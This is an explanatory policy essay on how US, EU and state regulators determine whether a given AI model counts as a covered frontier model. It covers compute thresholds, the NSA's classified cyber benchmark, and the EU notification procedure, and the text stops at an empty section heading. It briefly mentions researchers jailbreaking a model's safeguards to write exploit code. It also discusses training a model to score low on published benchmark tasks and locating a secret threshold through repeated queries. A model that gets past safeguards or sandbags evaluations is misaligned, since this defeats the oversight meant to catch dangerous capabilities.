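# How regulators should answer whether a specific AI model falls under oversight

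## What does it mean to ask whether an AI model is covered?

Several governments have rules that apply only to the most capable artificial intelligence models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union has such rules in its AI Act, California and New York have them in state law, and Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary federal scheme in the United States. The duties differ, but under every scheme someone has to decide whether a particular model is covered. An official decision on that question is called a coverage determination.

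Suppose a developer is halfway through training a model and wants to know whether releasing it will bring legal duties. The developer can work out the answer from its own plans if the duties depend on how much computing the training uses, but if they depend on what the finished model can do, nobody can run the tests yet. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that developers wanted to know early whether models still in development were likely to fall under the federal scheme. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described officials encouraging companies to submit models as close to public release as possible rather than at an early stage. Both positions are reasonable, since developers need the answer while they can still change their plans and officials would like to wait until there is something to measure.

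Leaving the question open hurts both companies and the public. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a company unsure of a rule's scope may do more than the rule requires, or break it by accident and pay a penalty. The public is then less protected, and there is more litigation about who the rule applies to.

### Determinations, advance rulings and designations

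Much of the time, no official decides whether a model is covered. The developer reads the rule, works out whether it applies to its model, and acts accordingly. A coverage determination becomes necessary when the developer cannot tell or when the regulator disagrees with the developer's conclusion.

Older fields of law let people ask an agency, before they act, how the law applies to the facts they state. The agency's answer is called an advance ruling. In American tax law, it usually takes the form of a letter ruling. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Annual Procedural Updates* (2025) quotes the official definition, a written determination that answers a taxpayer's written inquiry about the taxpayer's status or the tax effects of its acts, and that the taxpayer must request before filing the return. In customs law, the World Trade Organization's rules, reproduced in the TFA Database's *Article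 3*, define an advance ruling as a written decision, given to an applicant before the goods arrive, on how customs will treat them on arrival. The World Customs Organization's *Advance Rulings* gives the purpose as certainty and predictability, so that traders can base business decisions on a binding answer.

It matters that both the request and the ruling are in writing. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026) rules out oral rulings, and also written rulings in response to oral requests. The stated facts matter too, and they are harder for an AI developer to provide than for an importer. An importer can describe a consignment of shoes completely before it ships, but a developer describing an unfinished model has to forecast some of the facts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow for this. A developer who argues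 that its model should escape the strictest category may cite forecast benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from how performance grows with the size of a training run. If the Commission agrees and the facts later change substantially, the developer has to notify it again.

The model also keeps changing. The Commission treats everything from the start of the main training run onwards as the same model, including improvements the same developer makes after release. A model assessed in March may therefore be able to do much more by September.

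A designation is a coverage determination that the regulator makes on its own initiative or over the developer's objection. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. American usage is looser. Executive Order 14409 uses "designation" even when the developer has asked whether its model is covered. The narrower meaning is worth keeping because a company that requests a determination needs different protections from one that receives it against its will.

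### Covered, safe, and free to release

People often confuse three questions about a new model: whether the rules cover it, whether it is safe, and whether its developer may release it. Any combination of answers is possible.

A model can fall under the rules and still be safe to use. The Commission's guidelines say that a developer cannot take a model out of the EU's strictest category by pointing to the safeguards it has built or plans to build. The safeguards count later, when the developer shows how it is meeting its duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, likewise applied its definition of a powerful model even where the developer had added technical barriers to misuse. In both schemes, coverage depends on what the model could do, and a safety assessment is one of the things that coverage triggers. People can also do harm with models that fall outside the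 rules. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) lists deepfakes, scams and discrimination among the harms that people can do with less advanced AI.

Whether a model is covered is also a separate question from whether its release needs permission. The American order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), says that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises a mandatory licence or permit. For the EU, the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists extra duties for the most capable models, which include evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft, but does not list a release permit.

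In practice the separation is less clean, at least in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It lists this among the government's other approaches, apart from the order's voluntary review. The headline of Conner's Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), calls the federal scheme a "de facto" licensing system. A developer may therefore have good reason to expect that a covered model will be held up. Regulators should still decide whether a model is covered separately from whether it is safe. If they exempt a model because it seems well guarded, they have judged its safety before anyone has assessed it.

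### How the rules draw the line

The simplest boundary is a compute threshold, which counts the arithmetic that goes into training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The EU draws its line at 10²⁵ FLOP and California and New York draw theirs at 10²⁶, as Rijo (2026) confirms in *Explaining frontier model*. Engineers commonly estimate the total by multiplying three numbers: six, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives

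6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That model is just over the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and at about an eighth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Many models appear to fall between the two. Sexton, drawing on counts by the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025 and that only a handful were thought to be above 10²⁶.

However, lawmakers use compute only as a proxy for risk. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. As training methods improve, developers can build highly capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold starts to miss models it should cover.

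A capability threshold avoids this because it depends on what the model can do. The usual measure is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, coverage depends on whether a model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Some tests combine compute and capability. One version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The legislature dropped that wording before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed.

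A law can also base coverage on the company instead of the model. It might apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and some people would go further and regulate the developer as a whole. The final text of SB 1047 included a condition that training cost more than $100 million, which measured spending on one model rather than the size of the company. A very large company could have stayed under that threshold by training a cheap model, which a revenue test would not allow.

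### What a developer can work out alone

A developer seldom needs an agency to tell it whether it is above or below a revenue or compute threshold. Its accounts show its revenue, and it can estimate compute from its plans because it has to reserve the machines before training starts. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the main run begins.

A model's training compute may not settle whether it is covered. To decide whether a model is "general-purpose", the European Commission's guidelines use a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. One of their examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech. It meets both criteria but falls outside the definition if transcription is all it does well, so someone still has to judge whether a model's abilities are too narrow for it to count as general-purpose.

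Whether a developer can tell if its model meets a capability test depends on how much the regulator publishes. If the benchmark, the pass mark and the testing conditions are all public, the developer can run the test itself once the model exists. Neither of the main schemes currently makes all three public. The American threshold is classified, and Axios reported that the framework built around it gives no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". The EU's test is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission says that this is not a fixed level. To apply it, a developer would have to know how its model compares with its rivals' best models, some of which may appear only weeks before its own release. When a developer can't run the test itself, it is worth asking the agency for an answer. The EU reduces the problem by presuming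 that any model above 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies, so the developer has to argue for an exception.

### General rules and individual decisions

An agency can make law by writing a general rule or by deciding individual cases. A general rule binds everyone it describes, including companies that do not exist yet. An individual decision, which American lawyers call an adjudication, applies the law to one party's facts and binds that party. Others may read it as a sign of how the agency thinks, but legal systems differ on how far they can rely on it.

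General rules are slow to make in the United States. An agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, takes public comments, answers them, publishes the final rule, and then normally waits at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time up to publication of the final rule at several months to several years. White House review of the most significant rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department's export control office did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on AI chip sales to China.

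According to the same paper, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers in the 1990s and defined them by how many million theoretical operations they could perform each second. A numerical rule about hardware is the easiest kind to write, but ordinary commercial machines soon reached the threshold. The government kept raising it until the measure itself stopped making sense, and for several years the controls did little.

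A rule about capabilities is harder. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court largely let agencies choose between making rules and deciding case by case, and gave three reasons an agency might prefer to decide case by case. The agency may meet a problem it could not have foreseen, it may lack the experience to commit to a firm rule, or the problem may vary too much for any rule to capture. All three reasons apply to AI capabilities. The European Commission reached a similar view about which models are general-purpose. It found a precise list of capabilities unfeasible, used compute instead, and added that "a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary".

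A general capability rule is still possible, because the Commission can add benchmarks to the EU's test through formal legislation of its own. Until it does, the agency decides model by model, and those decisions together make up its law on capability.

### Four standards for judging a system of determinations

Consistency comes first because it is what most people mean by fairness here. Two models that are alike in the relevant respects should get the same answer. A compute threshold makes this almost automatic. With a capability test, two similar models may be given different tests six months apart, and the frontier may move in the meantime. The models could then correctly get opposite answers, which an outsider would find hard to distinguish from favouritism.

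Precedent is the effect of one ruling on other people's later cases. If an agency tells one developer that its model falls outside the rules, a rival with a similar model will want to know whether it can count on the same treatment. To judge that, the rival has to know that the ruling exists and, ideally, the agency's reasons for it. Under the WTO's customs rules, governments should try to publish information on rulings of significant interest to others, while protecting commercial secrets. The AI Act requires a public list of the models in its strictest category, which is useful, but a list of names doesn't include the reasons a rival would need.

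A good system also resists forum shopping, the practice of choosing the authority, timing or wording of a request to get a favourable answer. A developer might ask early, while its forecasts are still modest, or describe the model by its weakest results. It might also approach whichever office seems most lenient; Axios reports that the federal review involves officials from across the administration instead of a single office.

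Capacity is whether the agency has the people, expertise and equipment to answer properly and in time. The number of models to assess could be large. Sexton cites a projection of 357 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by 2030. The Congressional Research Service noted that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources will be available for building benchmarks. Giving full written reasons for every decision would help later developers predict whether their own models are covered, but it would also make developers wait longer for an answer.

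## How does the United States decide which models are "covered frontier models"?

Under Executive Order 14409, the government measures how good an AI model is at hacking, and a model above a secret threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, has the main role. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. The White House hasn't published the framework that explains how this works, so most of what the public knows comes from people who attended briefings or heard about them. Before the framework existed, the government held back Anthropic and OpenAI models by other means.

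### What the order provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to develop a test and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA). They had to consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the Commerce Department.

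A classified benchmarking process tests models for "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that reaches a set threshold should count as covered. The order doesn't specify a benchmark or a score. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, pointed out that it also leaves open which factors will determine the threshold. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model did.

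The order doesn't make clear who decides whether a particular model is covered. It gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. The preceding sentence is about determining the threshold, so on a narrow reading the director only sets the threshold and someone else could apply it. Commentators have mostly read the order more broadly, as also letting the director decide whether a particular model is covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, Tech Policy Press and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) all read it this way.

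The director doesn't have to consult the Commerce Department on the determination, although Commerce houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian centre for testing AI. Wilson Sonsini expects coverage decisions to be a classified intelligence function rather than a public rulemaking process. There is still a practical case for giving the job to the NSA, which *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models by attacking them.

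Under Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government to determine whether a model under development is covered, which is the closest that American AI policy comes to an advance ruling. However, the order doesn't require a written answer, reasons or a deadline, and it doesn't specify whether the answer still applies if the model later improves. The unpublished framework may address some of these gaps. Asking also has a drawback, since the Congressional Research Service expects companies that take part to face more probing questions about how they built and tested their models.

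If a model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that the developer and the government choose together to get the model early. The 30 days come before this limited release, not the public one. For example, a developer that plans to give its model to partners on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September. The order sets no deadline for public release.

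Discussions of the order tend to overlook that the government also wants to identify covered models so that defenders can use them. Section 2 directs officials to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to these models where appropriate. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software is useful for repairing them.

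### How voluntary the process is

A developer can decline to ask about its model or hand it over, and section 3(c) of the order bars mandatory licensing. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weakness of this voluntary approach is that the review will have gaps if major developers don't take part.

A developer can't opt out of being assessed, though. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the order tells the NSA to benchmark AI models whether or not their developers take part, and quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who warned that the label itself "isn't voluntary at all". If the NSA labels a model that nobody has asked about, the label still counts as a designation, and the developer might not hear of it. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency wants broad access to models, but that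 its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

The bar on licensing is also narrow, limiting only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5(a) leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so a department that can already stop a transaction under another law can still do so.

Section 5(c) says that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that gets no answer, or one it thinks is wrong, therefore can't sue under the order, though another law might allow a suit. This clause is standard for a voluntary scheme, but the inability to sue matters more if other companies, customers or officials treat the government's answer as permission to release a model.

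### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

The government used one of those existing powers on 12 June, ten days after the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

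This was an "is informed" letter under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Those regulations normally apply to everyone who exports a listed item, but BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

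Commerce relied on two provisions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them as:

- section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia;
- section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

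The action was not based on Executive Order 14409. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The order, by contrast, requires the NSA director to consult at least three other offices.

Lawyers doubted that the export rules reach this far. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued advisory opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown says that companies have relied widely on those opinions and that they are still on the BIS website. The letter to Anthropic nevertheless treated remote access as needing a licence. This is worrying for anyone designing a system of advance rulings, because BIS took a different position without withdrawing the published opinions on which an industry had built its practice.

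Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a related argument from the text of the regulations. Inside the United States, giving a foreign national controlled technology counts as an export only if the technology is "released." Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a technique known as distillation. The essay counters that the regulations don't treat giving a foreign national a compiled program as this kind of export, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code.

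Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he thought a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside.

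The factual dispute began after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and used it to identify software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited them. Former White House lead AI adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

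If Anthropic was right about the other models, the government treated similar models differently. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. The Defense Department was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which made it harder for outsiders to rule out a grudge. The government could answer that it was responding to a specific failure that a trusted company had demonstrated. But without a published standard or written findings, outsiders could not check which account was correct.

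Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 still required a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's reference to "the Covered Models". The term appears to be the letter's own shorthand rather than a finding under the executive order, whose threshold was not due for another five weeks.

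On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, Commerce withdrew them altogether. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that stopped the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane, a law firm that advises government contractors, objected that Commerce's letter gave no criteria for restoring the requirement and offered Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal.

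The action was not a coverage determination, because it began when safeguards failed and ended when they were improved, whereas coverage depends on what a model can do. But other developers learned from it that a model with strong cyber abilities could face a compulsory order, even though the new scheme was described as voluntary.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, two White House offices, the cyber director's office and the science and technology office, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The NSA, which has the central role under the order, was not one of the two offices.

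OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July and OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days after the preview opened, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) and earlier Axios reporting.

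In this case the government made a request and, as far as anyone has reported, issued no legal order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the request was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI felt pressure, but the company described the limited preview as part of its continuing work with the government, and there is no public evidence of a threat. Although the Center strongly criticizes the administration, it allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

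Critics with very different politics complained about the lack of a standard. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks that PYMNTS reproduced. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules. The administration could fairly say in June that it hadn't had time to write a standard, since the order had given officials until 1 August and both episodes were over by then.

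### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, and it went through the contents with companies the next day. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities, and present a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.

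This doesn't match the order very well, because the order bases coverage on cyber capabilities alone and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. "National security risk" could cover far more than hacking, such as help with biological weapons, or it could just be another way of describing a model above the NSA's threshold. No public document settles which reading is right. If it is the second, coverage would depend mostly on the classified threshold, and the loose wording would matter less. If the conditions are separate, officials could find that a model above the threshold is still not covered because it is no longer state of the art.

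The first condition is clearer, at least for models already available. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. It applies however capable the model is, so developers have a reason to consider how they release a model as well as what it can do. Companies that work with open weights were still unsure whether they could voluntarily submit a model.

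Under the reported procedure, the model would stay in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who used it and only limited access for employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean that a developer's own staff would have limited use of their model while the government examined it. For a company that uses its unreleased models to write code and do research, a month without full access could hurt more than the delay in selling the product.

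The officials prefer models that are close to release, which removes much of the benefit of asking early. By then a developer has spent most of the money for the model and may have promised customers a release date. Giving a provisional answer early and a final one later would solve this problem, but nobody has reported that the framework provides for this.

### What has become public since

The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the campaign group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of government records by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Marcus (2026), who received copies, described the framework as "very partly" revealed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In mid-October Conner still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.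 The accord the White House signed with AI companies at the end of September didn't settle that question, since it concerns the companies' internal controls and outside audits.

There is some evidence that officials have made decisions in private. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or companies, or give the grounds for the decisions, so readers cannot tell whether officials found that these models were covered and then asked for a delay, or simply asked for one as they did with GPT-5.6. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a new Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing"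 what the administration already does.

So a developer reading the news in December 2026 could learn that the government sometimes holds models back, but not how to keep its own from being held back. It couldn't compare its model with those that had been through the process, because it wouldn't know which models had.

### Should the threshold be secret?

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and secrecy is much easier to justify for the benchmark. A good test of hacking ability contains realistic attacks, or at least shows which kinds of attack worry the NSA. A foreign government could use a published version to measure and improve its own models. Developers could also misuse it, for example by training a model to do badly on the published tasks while keeping its other hacking abilities.

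The NSA could in principle describe the types of task and the level of performance that counts without releasing any task, much as exam boards publish a syllabus and a pass mark but not the questions. This would reduce the risk but not remove it. Developers could use the information to plan properly, but some could also use it to aim just below the threshold, and a rival state could learn roughly what level of ability the United States considers dangerous.

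Keeping the threshold secret also causes problems inside the companies. A developer can't pass classified information to staff who lack a security clearance, so the researchers who decide how to train a model may not know whether their choices will bring it under the scheme, even if a few of their colleagues do.

Keeping the framework itself private is harder to defend, because a description of how to submit a model, how the government protects it and how long a review takes would be of little use to a hacker. The White House has defended the decision only briefly in public. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official told Axios. The order doesn't require publication, but that isn't a reason to withhold the document.

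Critics have objected most strongly on grounds of competition. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework, then attended the August meeting with Meta, Nvidia and some others. Companies that weren't invited had to rely on press reports. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Smaller laboratories told Nolan they also worried that customers would come to prefer closed models they saw as "government-approved".

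The briefed companies have an advantage, but its effect on other companies is probably uneven. Many of the companies that weren't briefed make models too weak to be covered, so they lose little by not knowing the details. Even the briefed companies reportedly didn't get a clear definition of "state of the art". The company with the most to lose is one building a closed model close to the frontier for the first time. It has to decide how much security to build and when to promise a release without hearing from officials what to expect, as its established rivals have. The White House said in August that it was talking to "many more" companies than the original three, which would narrow the gap if those companies received the same information.

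Members of the public, who don't submit models, have a different complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI rules, called the framework the rulebook for keeping companies from endangering people and argued, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Unless outsiders can see the framework, they can't judge whether the government is reviewing the right models, even if every developer in the country has been briefed.

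### How chemicals law handles a secret list

American chemicals law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes or imports a new chemical, and a chemical is new if it isn't on the agency's inventory. Part of the inventory is confidential because the identity of some chemicals is a trade secret. The public version gives only a generic name for these, so a company can't always tell from it whether its chemical is listed.

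Under 40 CFR 720.25, a company can ask the EPA whether its chemical is on the confidential list. The EPA answers only if it finds that the company has a "bona fide intent" to make or import the chemical commercially. To show this, the company gives the chemical's exact identity, signs a statement of its intent, and describes its research so far and the intended use. These requirements stop competitors from submitting repeated guesses to find out what is on the list. The agency has 30 days from a complete submission to reply.

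The EPA keeps its list confidential but still tells each company what it needs to know about its own product, through a known procedure and within a fixed time. This shows that a regulator can keep some information secret and still give dependable answers. The text of the AI order has no equivalent procedure, but a developer asking about a model could reasonably expect the same treatment, even if it never learns where the threshold is.

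But a secret threshold is harder to protect than a secret list. If the EPA confirms that one chemical is listed, the company learns only about that chemical, whereas each answer about an AI model helps to locate the threshold for all models. Suppose a developer has its own hacking test, scored from 0 to 100, and its scores rise and fall with the NSA's. The developer could ask first about a version that scores 50, then about one that scores 25 or 75, depending on the answer, and halve the remaining range each time. Seven answers would be enough to find the threshold to within one point, because seven halvings divide the range into 128 parts. A rule that developers may ask only about models they intend to release would prevent most of this, because few companies have seven such models in a year.

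Chemical companies and AI developers also have opposite incentives when deciding whether to ask. A chemical company wants its product to be on the list, because it can then skip the notice required for a new chemical, and it breaks the law if it guesses wrong. An AI developer that learns its model is covered can expect a review of up to 30 days, and under a voluntary scheme it faces no penalty for never asking. A good inquiry procedure would help developers who want an answer, but it wouldn't persuade the others to ask.

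### One official, two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that advises on science policy, objects to how the decision is made. On its reading of the order, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the government has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. Many agencies both write and apply rules, but the rules are usually public, so a company can point out when an agency has misapplied one. A company can't do that when the rule is secret, which strengthens the case for a second opinion.

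The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, non-profit institutions that do long-term technical work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cybersecurity staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because it is currently unclear why one hospital or bank gets early access to a model and another doesn't.

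An extra assessor would take time and money, which the Federation considers manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Independence from the government is a harder problem. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The assessors would have no stake in a developer's success, but they might hesitate to tell an important client that its threshold was badly drawn or that it had scored a model wrongly. They could still catch technical errors, such as a faulty test or incorrect model settings, without making anything public. But a confidential check by the department's own contractors would be less reassuring to a company that suspected officials of singling it out.

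## How do EU law, California law and a bill in Congress decide?

EU law, California law and a bill written in Congress in July 2026 all start from the amount of computing used to train a model. In all three, the threshold is public and the developer makes the first assessment. Only the EU has a procedure in which officials then decide about an individual model.

### Two ways into the EU's strictest category

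The EU puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also put a model in the category, even below that threshold, by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

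*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that passing the threshold is therefore enough to put a model in the category, but that models below it can also be included. In practice, the developer has to argue that a model above the threshold should be left out, and the Commission usually has to argue that a model below it should be included.

The Commission must change the number through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when necessary to keep up with the technology. The number was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

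### Estimating the compute

Suppose a start-up in Lyon plans to begin training a language model on 1 March 2027 and to sell access to it across the EU. It has reserved 20,000 chips for 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and the start-up expects to get 40% of that on average. The total is

20,000 × 2,500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

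Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can use either this method or the formula based on parameters and training data. It generally has to count all the computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. If the start-up has another model write 100 practice answers and keeps the best ten for its private training data, it has to count the computing for all 100. It can leave out the computing for safety tests and for experiments whose results it threw away, even if its engineers learned from them.

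A developer that uses distillation can also leave out the computing that went into training the larger model. A small model can gain much of the ability of a model far above the threshold while its own count stays below the threshold. It would then fall into the category only if the Commission designated it.

The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. This margin doesn't affect the Lyon start-up, because even the low end of its range, 1.4 × 10²⁵, is above the threshold. A developer that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ might be over the threshold, since the true figure could be almost 1.2 × 10²⁵. The guidelines tell developers below the threshold to keep checking their use of computing during and after training, and to notify the Commission if they find they will cross it.

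### Notifying the Commission and arguing for an exception

The start-up finishes its estimate on 1 February. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires it to notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after it knows that the model will pass the threshold. Its deadline is therefore 15 February, two weeks before training begins. In the notification, the company gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the estimate. It files the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform described in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

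The start-up can use the same notification to argue that its model is an exception. It has to supply the evidence, and the European Commission will judge whether that evidence is "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Besides benchmark results or forecasts, the Commission strongly advises developers to describe anything that affects what the model can do, such as its architecture, its training data and the tools it will use. Officials also look at how far the model is above the threshold, and the start-up's is at twice the threshold. If its leading rivals are training with fifty times as much computing as it is, it can reasonably argue that its model won't match theirs.

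The procedure protects the developer more than anything in the American order does. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the start-up a draft of the decision and hear its response. The start-up can also see the Commission's file on its case, except for other people's confidential information. The Commission gives reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

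The weak point is speed, because Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and the developer's duties continue while the developer waits. The Lyon training run passes 10²⁵ FLOP about halfway through, around 15 March, and from then on the start-up has to assess the model's risks and protect the model against theft. If the Commission accepts the start-up's arguments on 1 May, the extra duties end when the start-up is told, but by then it may already have paid for much of the work it was hoping to avoid. If the Commission rejects them, the duties continue, having applied since mid-March.

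The Commission can reverse a favourable answer if the facts change substantially or if the start-up gave incomplete or misleading information.

Only developers who notify can use this procedure. A company planning a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might want assurance that the Commission won't designate the model later, but Article 52 doesn't let it request a decision. It can talk to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The guidelines encourage informal contact during training but give legal effect only to formal decisions.

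### Designation, reassessment and the public list

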